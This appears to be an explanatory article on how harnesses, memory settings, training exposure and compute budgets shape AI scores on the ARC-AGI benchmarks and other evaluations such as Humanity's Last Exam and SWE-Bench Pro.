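Ryan Greenblatt's result is the easiest to interpret. He had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each task and checked them on the demonstrations, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). In one call, GPT-4o scored 9% on the public evaluation tasks and 5% on the semi-private ones, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to model providers' servers during tests. So sampling and checking accounted for most of his 43%. Greenblatt also found that doubling the number of programs added roughly the same number of points each time.

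GPT-4o still contributed a great deal. ARC Prize estimated that a brute-force search would need to try more than 100 million programs per task to beat the benchmark. GPT-4o's first guess was usually wrong, but its guesses were evidently far better than blind ones.

Jeremy Berman's harness evolves programs over generations by revising those that do best on the demonstrations. His first version used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had scored 14% on the semi-private tasks in one call. His 2025 version evolved written instructions instead of code. E. Pang's harness, from the same year, evolved code and built up a library of reusable parts. Moghe and Chin, who collected the costs of these harnesses, report that Pang's cost less than a third as much as Berman's and scored only 2.5 points lower.

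OpenAI's o3 preview was a bigger jump, and it came from a model that reasons at length before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two settings. The larger one used 172 times as much compute and scored about 12 points higher. Dividing the total tokens by the number of samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both settings, so the extra compute went into more samples rather than longer ones. ARC Prize did not know how the system combined its 1,024 samples into an answer, but speculated that some kind of evaluator model guided the process. The costs in the table use OpenAI's later o3-pro prices. A person solved the tasks for about $5 each.

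ARC Prize believes that giving an older model more compute would not have produced this result. The scores support the milder claim that the new model made much better use of its computation, since Greenblatt's harness spent about 15 times as much per task as the smaller o3 setting and scored 33 points lower. But a large ensemble of inexpensive contest entries, with none of o3's general abilities, had reached 81% on the private tasks by the end of 2024.

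ARC-AGI-1 can no longer rank the best models. Ten entries in ARC Prize's list have the same score, 98.5%, probably because they all fail the same few items. Those items may be ambiguous or contain mistakes. For comparison, two people who took the original private test scored 97% and 98%.

### ARC-AGI-2: scores and costs

ARC-AGI-2 came out in 2025 with harder tasks in the same format, and scores fell sharply. Claude Opus 4 scored highest among the models ARC Prize tested in the middle of that year, at 8.6%. The released version of o3, which differs from the preview, scored 6.5% at its high setting. Scores then rose faster than they had on ARC-AGI-1.

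| Year | System | Method | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | One call | 8.6% | $1.93 |
| 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | Training during the test | 24.0% (private set) | $0.20 |
| 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | One call | 31% | $0.81 |
| 2025 | Poetiq, with Gemini 3 Pro | Refinement harness | 54% | $31 |
| 2026 | Imbue, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Evolution of Python programs | 95.1% (public set) | $8.71 |
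| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | One call | 61.4% | $0.04 |
| 2026 | GPT-6.2 | One call | 95.8% | – |
| 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, contest winner | Offline contest entry | 91.25% (private set) | – |

Poetiq's harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by 23 points at 38 times the cost. The best verified model without a harness at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task, according to ARC Prize (2025). Poetiq reports that Opus 4.5 with the harness was nearly as accurate as Gemini with it, at about $60 a task. The harness as a whole helped, but without a comparison with independent programs at the same cost, we can't tell how much revision itself added.

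Imbue applied one harness, with the same prompts, to three models of very different strength. The scores all come from the public set, so they are not fully comparable with the official ones. The "failures removed" column shows the gain divided by the share of tasks the model failed in one call.

| Model | One call | With the harness | Failures removed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.1% | 34.0% | 25% | $2.67 |
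| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.0% | 61.4% | 42% | $2.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.1% | 95.1% | 59% | $8.71 |

By the usual measure of points gained, the harness helped the strongest model least, adding seven points compared with more than twenty for the others. But it removed more than half of that model's failures and only a quarter of Kimi K2.5's. This fits how repeated sampling works, because a stronger model that fails a task once is more likely to produce a correct program on another try.

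Contest entries, which must run offline on limited hardware and so can't use the large commercial models, improved just as quickly. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and that Chen's winning score was almost four times the previous year's. Frieder (2026) describes one contest entry in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. It reached 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard with four graphics processors and twelve hours. Several agents write and test programs separately, then a refiner inspects their solutions and revises the outputs. The system also uses a compressed open model and reinforcement learning on records of the agents' work. Frieder attributes the result to many such choices together, so the loop shouldn't get all the credit.

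Program search without a neural network has not kept up. The purely symbolic search in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. But it cost $0.000035 a task and beat every mid-2025 language model in ARC Prize's comparison, although the task sets differed.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

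In the harnesses of Greenblatt, Berman, Poetiq and Imbue, the model's weights stay fixed. Chollet and colleagues also use the term "refinement loop" for methods that adjust a network's weights during the test, so that the network is the program being revised. NVARC's contest entry worked this way, and the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Guan Wang and colleagues published in June 2025, in effect did too. HRM attracted wide attention because it reportedly scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 27 million parameters.

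The paper credited a design inspired by the brain, in which a slow planning module and a fast working module update a shared internal state. In an outer loop around these modules, the network predicts an output grid, then decides whether to stop or feed the prediction back in for another pass.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) examined which part of HRM produced the gains. HRM scored 32% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, at $1.48 per task, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. In an ablation, ARC Prize replaced HRM's two modules with a same-sized transformer, the standard design for language models, while keeping the rest of the system. Without any tuning, the transformer version scored within about five points of HRM. HRM used more computation, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

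The outer loop mattered much more. Adding one round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. These experiments varied the number of passes during training. The testers also trained a network with 16 passes but allowed it only one during the test. It still scored more than 15 points higher than a network that used one pass in both training and testing, and allowing more passes during the test added less than that. Most of the loop's benefit therefore came from training, presumably because a network that has learned to improve its drafts also writes better first drafts.

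HRM trains on the demonstration pairs of the tasks in the test, but not on their test answers, and learns which transformation goes with each puzzle's identification code. During the test, it receives an input grid and the puzzle's code without the demonstrations, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose code is new to it.

The Tiny Recursive Model, a successor with 7 million parameters, scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It can revise its answer up to 16 times, but its first step achieves about 94% of its final accuracy, according to Roye-Azar and colleagues, as summarised by Moghe and Chin. About ten points of its score come from running the network on 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde matched both systems with a small transformer trained in an hour and a half on one graphics card. This result supports ARC Prize's conclusion about the architecture.

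HRM is therefore good evidence that a loop can help train a small network, but weak evidence about harnesses such as Poetiq's, in which a large model with fixed weights revises its answers during the test.

### Practice on similar puzzles

Some of the rise in scores may have come from practice. Every ARC task has a new rule, but a model can learn the format and the kinds of rules the designers tend to use.

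OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the public training tasks. This broke no rule, because ARC Prize publishes those tasks for people to learn from. But ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so the training's effect on the score was unknown.

The evidence that Google's Gemini 3 was trained on ARC data is indirect. ARC Prize's prompt presents each grid as rows of digits and mentions neither ARC nor any colours. Yet in its reasoning, Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the correct ARC colours. Chollet and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC data. They can't tell whether it was included deliberately or how much it helped.

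Knowing the colours doesn't solve a puzzle. Chollet and colleagues are more concerned that the public and private tasks may be so alike that heavy practice on the public ones is enough to do well on both. The private score would then overstate how well the model adapts to unfamiliar tasks. ARC Prize's work on HRM gives some idea of how much practice can help. The network scored 31% when it trained only on the demonstrations of the evaluation tasks, and 41% when it also trained on 560 other puzzles. A large language model might gain more or less.

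Gemini 3 Pro had the same training whether or not it ran in Poetiq's harness, so the 23 additional points came from what happened during the test, not from practice. Practice can still make the loop more effective, because a model trained on many ARC puzzles is likely to propose more plausible rules for the loop to check. Chollet and colleagues similarly argue that a loop outside the model helps only when the model already has enough knowledge of the domain. A harness might add much less to a model that had never encountered ARC.

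Differences between generations of models are harder to interpret. Models' reasoning improved between Claude Opus 4, which scored 8.6%, and GPT-6.2, which scored 95.8%, but their exposure to ARC-like puzzles may also have grown, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

Results on public tasks require more caution because the answers are online. HRM's score fell from 41% on public tasks to 32% on semi-private ones, and the smaller o3 setting fell from 82.8% to 75.7%. These drops on ARC-AGI-1 could mean only that the semi-private tasks were harder, since ARC Prize had not matched the two sets for difficulty. It did match them in ARC-AGI-2, so running Imbue's harness on the semi-private tasks there would be a useful check. Imbue submitted the harness for this, but ARC Prize had suspended such evaluations.

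### When one call beats an earlier harness

In July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 scored 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in one call, at $0.04 a task, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. The year before, Poetiq's harness had reached 54% at $31 a task, about 775 times as much. Language models no longer need an elaborate harness to reach 54%, so Poetiq's score did not prove that they require one.

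However, the newer model may still be refining its answers. DeepSeek's score rose from 46.0% at low reasoning effort to 56.0% at high and 61.4% at maximum, so longer thinking helped. Some of that thinking probably resembles what a harness does. Chollet and colleagues found passages in Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning where the model detects that its solution breaks a constraint and sets out to "explore alternative arrangements".

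Loops can also supply training data for a model before the test. Frieder's contest entry trained on recorded agent sessions, and a 2025 system called SOAR fine-tuned a model on records of its own search. If commercial developers do something similar, part of a new model's one-call score comes from training on the output of older harnesses.

A harness can still help a better model. Gemini 3.1 Pro in one call scored far above Poetiq's 54%, and Imbue's loop still removed more than half of the model's failures on the public tasks. The strongest models leave little room to repeat the experiment, since a perfect harness could add at most 4.2 points to GPT-6.2's score on ARC-AGI-2 and 1.5 points on ARC-AGI-1.

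## Why did one model score 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3?

Most of the difference comes from memory. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, so a player has to learn the rules by playing and then remember them. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, one of which let the model keep much more of what it had worked out. Neither harness included any information about how the games work.

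### Games without instructions

Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, the prompt for a model begins: "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It leaves out what the keys do and what counts as winning.

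Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial, sometimes so easy that random moves win it, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make them different from existing video games and from each other. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private.

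ARC Prize wants to measure how well a player handles a game the first time they see it. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how it tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco for comparison, giving them the same prompt as the models and one attempt per game. When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people completed each one. Many individual attempts failed. Among the public games, all ten players completed r11l, but only two of 14 completed bp35.

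### How the score works

For each level that an agent completes, ARC Prize compares the number of actions it took with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and an agent uses 20, it earns 25% for that level, the square of 10/20. With 100 actions, it would earn 1%. Without the squaring, an agent that used twice as many actions as a person would get half the credit, which ARC Prize thought too generous. To save money, the official tests stop an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, by which point it could earn only about 4%.

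The baseline is the median among the people who completed the level, or the slower of the two middle players if the number is even. This excludes people who got stuck, so the baseline is stricter than a typical participant's performance. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, but found that one lucky early choice by that player could make a level's baseline unreasonably hard to match. Switching to the median and raising the limit on each level's score together increased scores by about half a percentage point.

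An agent can earn more than 100% on a level by beating the baseline. ARC Prize's current documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, caps the level score at 115%. The text of the April 2026 paper gives the same cap, but the paper's equation applies it before squaring, which would allow 132%.

A game's score is an average of its level scores, in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. The score can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed. Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 10 actions each, and an agent needs 9 actions for each of the first four and 12 for the last. The first four levels earn 115% each and the last one earns 69%, so the game score is 99.8%. The paper's equation would give 100%, so the inconsistency makes little difference here.

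The total score is the average over all games, so it doesn't show how many the agent finished. An agent that completes every level but takes twice as many actions as people do scores 25%. An agent that matches people on the first three levels of every five-level game and then gets stuck scores 40%.

Because only moves in the game count as actions, an agent can consider and reject a thousand bad moves without lowering its score. A harness can take advantage of this by, for example, having the model write a program that simulates the game, testing plans in the simulation, and making only the best moves in the real game. The scoring therefore limits how much a system can experiment in the real game, but not how much reasoning or software it can use to choose each move.

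### The rule against custom harnesses

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model on the semi-private games, at 0.50%. ARC Prize excluded harnesses built for the benchmark from its official leaderboard and opened a community leaderboard where people could report those results themselves. It argued, much as Chollet had in 2019, that testing a model with a harness full of good advice measures the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness. It also argued that a future general intelligence would not need special help with each new task.

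ARC Prize based the decision partly on a test of a harness built by a small team at Duke University. The grids are so large that a model soon runs out of room to reread them all, so the harness let the model run Python code to search and process the record of its moves. The builders had access to three public games, and ARC Prize then tried the harness on the full public set, most of which the builders had not seen. On a variant of the game tr87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

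ARC Prize concluded from the tr87 result that the model could read the grids and use the controls, so the test's format wasn't holding it back. ARC Prize also concluded from the contrast with bp35 that engineered harnesses are not a useful measure of progress, because their success on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones.

The second conclusion goes further than these two results allow. The game tr87 was not one of the three that the builders worked with, so the harness worked on at least one new game. And bp35 is among the hardest public games for people too. Two of 14 players completed it, compared with six of 12 for tr87, so Opus 4.6 might have failed it with any harness. The test does show that a harness can make an enormous difference on one game and none on another, so a good result on a few games is a poor guide to the rest. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*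 lists the Duke team's agent at 50.2% on the whole public set.

Even the official test needed software around the model to present each grid, carry the model's reply to the next turn, and decide what to drop when the record grew too long. ARC Prize also changed this software over time. By the time it announced a score of 1.5% for a later Claude model, in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, it had reworded the standard prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward. "No harness" meant a simple harness that was the same for everyone, and its details could still help or hurt a model.

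### OpenAI's two settings

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. The score puzzled its developers because the model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. They read its attempts and found two problems with the official harness, which they describe in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had a record of its moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

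The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold only about 42 grids. One public level takes people around 50 actions, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model reached the end.

OpenAI replaced both features with settings it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation from one move to the next. Compaction replaces the older part of a long conversation with a condensed version, which loses some detail but keeps the main points. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% with the official harness to 38.3% with both settings, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. Sol also completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first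 level.

The saving in tokens fits OpenAI's explanation, since a model that remembers its plan doesn't have to work it out again before every move. But OpenAI gives no score for either setting alone, so we can't tell which mattered more. Sol was still some way from human performance, which OpenAI estimated at 48% for the average tester, based on published records of human games.

On the public games alone, the settings raised Sol's score slightly less than threefold. The fivefold difference between 38.3% and the official 7.8% doesn't show the effect of the settings alone, because the two scores come from different games.

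Press coverage made a similar comparison with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had just set the official record. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives its semi-private score as 30.16% at high reasoning effort, the only level ARC Prize had time to test. The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, compares that score with Sol's 38.3%. Finding out which model was better would have required running both on the same games with equally good memory.

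The official comparison may not have been fair to OpenAI either. According to The Decoder, the dispute was over whether ARC Prize had connected to Sol through an older interface that lacked features available in Anthropic's. If so, the harness helped Anthropic's model more than Sol, even though its rules were the same for both.

In response, Chollet ruled out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted a provider's general settings if it had not developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and all its customers could use them. Settings would then differ between providers, which he called "a potential parity issue" but considered acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

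This distinction is sensible because retained reasoning contains no information about the games and would help with almost any long task, so an improvement from it can't come from an engineer's advice about ARC-AGI-3. The distinction is harder to apply to a general coding agent, because someone has to write the software that connects it to the games and choose what that software shows the agent.

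### What the two harnesses preserved

ARC Prize adopted a version of Chollet's distinction when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September. It ran the model with two harnesses, both of which its *Official Testing Policy* now defines.

The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface. The model receives all the information it needs to solve the game, but it has to decide what to preserve in its visible notes. Astra was good at this. In one game it recorded the turn, its position, what it was carrying and its direction as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Elsewhere it listed the coordinates of the controls and its next moves in order. But anything it worked out privately and didn't write down was lost by the next turn.

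The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that a provider designed for its own model. For Astra, these were preserved reasoning and compaction, the same two kinds of features that OpenAI had tried with Sol. OpenAI doesn't let customers read the preserved reasoning, so ARC Prize could measure how much this setup improved the model's play but couldn't see what the model remembered.

ARC Prize tested six levels of reasoning effort on the semi-private games:

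| Reasoning effort | Score: Standard | Score: Provider Adapter | Cost: Standard | Cost: Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

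The 62.7% and 99.9% scores are the best results for each harness and come from different effort levels. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and more than 80 points at low effort.

Reasoning effort made a big difference in the Standard harness but very little difference in the Provider Adapter. A likely reason is that a model with poor memory has to work out the game again on every turn, so reasoning effort matters a lot each time. With better memory, it can work out a rule once and keep using it.

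Oddly, Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. Without private reasoning, the model may do more of its reasoning in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward. At low effort, it might reason privately and then lose that reasoning.

The bottom row also suggests that preserved reasoning doesn't explain the whole gap. If "none" means that the model does no private reasoning, the Provider Adapter has nothing to preserve at that setting, yet the model scored 61.5 points higher with it than with the Standard harness. Compaction, or some other difference in how the two harnesses handle the conversation, probably accounts for much of that difference. ARC Prize published no runs with only one of the two features, so the table isn't enough to separate their effects.

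The small differences between the Provider Adapter scores don't mean much, because each of the 55 semi-private games is worth 1.8 points and ARC Prize uses a single run instead of averaging several. Astra's 99.9% at high effort is therefore no evidence that it plays better at that setting than at maximum effort, where it scored 98.6%.

The Provider Adapter's higher scores did not come from spending more, since it was cheaper at every effort level. Across the public and semi-private games, Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level with both harnesses, and the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens on these. Across all runs, it was about 3.7 times as fast. Within each harness, maximum effort was the cheapest setting and no effort the most expensive, presumably because a model that plans well needs fewer turns. The 99.9% run still cost about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its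 human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each one they completed.

At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to complete the games.

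### Comparing the models fairly

After the launch, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. (OpenAI's launch post, which the company edited after publication, put Astra's score at 99.99%.) TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two models' scores came from different harnesses, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

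That is still an eightfold increase in less than two months, and memory features can't explain it, because neither model had them. TNW's headline therefore understates the model's contribution. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games in OpenAI's own experiment, while Astra with similar features reached 99.9% on the semi-private ones. The games were different, but that seems unlikely to account for a gap of more than 60 points. OpenAI needed both a much better model and a harness with memory features to get close to 100%.

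Which of Astra's scores is the better measure depends partly on what ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test. ARC Prize lists four abilities: exploring, modelling how a game works, working out the goal, and planning. The Standard harness adds a fifth, deciding what to write down before losing everything else. People in the testing centre had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The Provider Adapter is closer to their conditions in this respect, so I expect its score to reflect the four abilities better.

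The Standard harness has its own advantages. It treats providers alike, at least in principle, and testers can read everything the model carries forward. ARC Prize also believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. ARC Prize now reports both results under separate labels.

### Perfect scores on the public games

Several teams have scored about 100% on the public games with their own harnesses. NVIDIA did so with AVO, a coding agent it had first used to speed up GPU programs. AVO keeps a persistent memory of what it has tried, and a supervisor steps in when the agent seems to be repeating itself without making progress. Using Claude Opus 5, AVO completed all 183 levels in 6,624 actions and scored 100.00%.

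Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a simpler design, also with Opus 5. The harness saves every board to a log file. The model can search the log, write and run scripts, and put its next moves in another file for the harness to carry out. Over the 25 games, the model wrote 734 scripts. Strands Agents also mentions Schema, a more specialised harness with a similar score. It cites research in which keeping the history in a searchable log used between a sixth and a quarter as many billed tokens as Schema and another specialised harness.

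The community leaderboard has more examples, including Tycho at 100.0% for $2,986, Retrodict at 99.9% for $654 and baseline1 at 99.0% for $400. Retrodict requires any proposed rule to reproduce the game's recorded history before the agent makes another move. This resembles the refinement loops for ARC-AGI-1, with past frames in place of the demonstration pairs. But memory and code don't guarantee a high score. OpenClaw, a harness that ARC Prize adapted to the games in May, had both and scored 5.2%.

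The rise from a 30% baseline to 100% in NVIDIA's subtitle doesn't measure what AVO contributed. The article itself explains that ARC Prize's test used a different reasoning setting and a very different setup. The games also differed, because Opus 5's 30.16% comes from the semi-private set.

This matters because anyone can study the public games and adjust a harness until it handles them well. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. Nothing in NVIDIA's or Strands Agents' account suggests that they did this, but even an honest developer who knows the games may unintentionally make choices that suit them. Strands Agents says that developers use the same minimal harness in production, but its published code also uses tools from PRO-LONG, the harness that ARC Prize tried with Astra. PRO-LONG's makers helped test ARC-AGI-3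 before launch. By Chollet's distinction, the Strands Agents harness is partly a general tool and partly a custom one.

Some public scores come from models that were given instructions for the games. *ARC-AGI-Arcade* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 scored 100.00% on the public games and wrote manuals for them. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% using those manuals. Learning from another agent's notes is useful, but it is a different ability from working out an unfamiliar game.

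It is unclear which set is harder. The April paper describes the public games as "materially easier" than the private ones, which include the semi-private set. In its later testing policy, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and expects systems to score higher on the semi-private set. It doesn't explain the change there. Sol's results with the official harness fit the paper better, since it scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, but one weak result is little evidence. Scores on one set can't yet be reliably converted into scores on the other.

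| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with two memory settings | Public | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Official | Semi-private | 30.16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Strands Agents | Public | 99.95% |
| Claude Opus 5 | NVIDIA's AVO | Public | 100.00% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
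| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

The public scores show that Opus 5 can complete all 183 public levels when it has good memory and tools. Neither AVO nor the Strands harness has been run on the hidden games, so how well they would do there is unknown.

### Newer models

Other models have since caught up with Astra. By late November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.37%. Cheaper models often scored far lower, even when they did well on the older grid puzzles. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 but 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3.

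The list gives one score per release and doesn't name the harness. GPT-6's entry, 99.95%, can only be the Provider Adapter result, because Astra never got above 62.7% in the Standard harness. GPT-5.6's entry, 7.78%, is a Standard result, so anyone who compares the two scores repeats the error that TNW had to correct. For newer entries, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44%, the harness could matter as much as the model, so readers need to check which one was used before drawing conclusions from the ranking.

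## How much does the compute budget change a score, and how should it be reported?

Better memory made GPT-6 Astra both more accurate and cheaper to run on ARC-AGI-3, but higher scores more often come from using more compute. The size of the gain depends on the benchmark. In a June 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, raising the token budget from its usual level added about 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam and on FrontierMath, but only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks from real software projects. The rules for submitting answers also changed the scores a great deal, so readers need to know both the budget and the rules.

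### Seven benchmarks with large budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 models and seven benchmarks. The main experiment ran six of the models (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks, using the same simple harness. For the other two benchmarks, both about hacking, the researchers reused results that AISI had collected in a similar way from a partly different set of models.

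These runs differed from the usual test setup in three ways. Token budgets were larger, from 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. The harness compacted any conversation that passed 130,000 tokens. The model could submit up to 999 answers per run, either refining its last answer or trying a different approach. The harness ended a run early if another model classified at least three submissions in a row as equivalent.

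In the main experiment, each model had five runs per task in each of two conditions. Without feedback, the harness responded to every submission with "Your answer has been saved", whether it was right or wrong. With oracle feedback, the harness reported whether the answer was right, and the run ended at the first correct answer. HealthBench, a medical test, gives partial credit, so its oracle feedback was the number of points earned.

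### What the extra tokens added

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
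| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gains are averages over the six models and both conditions. Where the usual budget is a range, McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from the top of the range. The budgets grew by very different factors, so the last column shows the gain per tenfold increase, which is the gain divided by log10(new budget ÷ old budget).

The small gain on TerminalBench, which tests work at a computer's command line, was 1.3 points from a budget increase of only 37%. If each further 37% increase added the same amount, ten times the tokens would add about nine points. The experiment doesn't show whether the score would keep rising this way.

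Scores on SWE-Bench Pro seem to have levelled off by 16 million tokens, but compute still matters there because many testers allow much less. For example, the 50-turn limit in the original benchmark paper corresponds to about 473,000 tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks.

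On Humanity's Last Exam, little of the gain can have come from thinking longer about a single answer. Each call allowed the model 16,000 tokens of reasoning and no tools, so most of the extra tokens went to additional answers. The 11.9-point gain is the average of 15.5 points with oracle feedback and 8.3 without it.

The FrontierMath result is the least certain. It is based on only 12 problems, so each one counts for 8.3 points and the average gain is about one and a half problems. The gain also varied widely between models. The problems are public, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

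HealthBench scores stopped rising within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that compute helps most where a system can check its own work, for example by running code, and that it can't do that in a medical conversation. But McFadyen and colleagues can't rule out other explanations, including a poorly suited harness or a grader that doesn't give better answers higher scores.

Attempts at hacking tasks can be checked, since an attack either works or fails, and very large budgets helped models solve more of these tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. One of the two hacking benchmarks, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

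### Resubmission and feedback

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how far the score rose between the first submission and the last one that made any difference:

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with oracle feedback | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain (without / with) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
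| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |

These points overlap with those in the first table, so adding the two would count some points twice. On SWE-Bench Pro, resubmission raised scores by about 14 points on average, while the larger budget raised them by 0.3, because the useful resubmissions already fit within the usual budget.

Oracle feedback made by far the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. The models got about 24% of the questions right on the first submission, and reached about 33% without feedback and about 50% with it. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions to prevent guessing by elimination, but a model told that its answer is incorrect can still rule it out and try the next most likely one.

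Feedback may also help just by making the model keep trying. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98% of runs without feedback ended because the model kept giving the same answer, compared with 46% of runs with feedback. In successful runs, models with feedback didn't need fewer submissions to reach the correct answer, and on this benchmark they needed slightly more. This suggests that feedback mostly kept them from settling on a wrong answer.

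Feedback had a statistically clear effect only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Programmers can often get similar feedback by running tests, but someone with an unanswered research question can't.

### Which submission counts

The study credited a run if any of its submissions was correct, even in the condition without feedback. Like pass@k, this scoring uses the answer key to select the correct submission, so the model didn't have to choose among its answers. The 9.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam are therefore an upper limit on what a user would gain by asking the model to try again.

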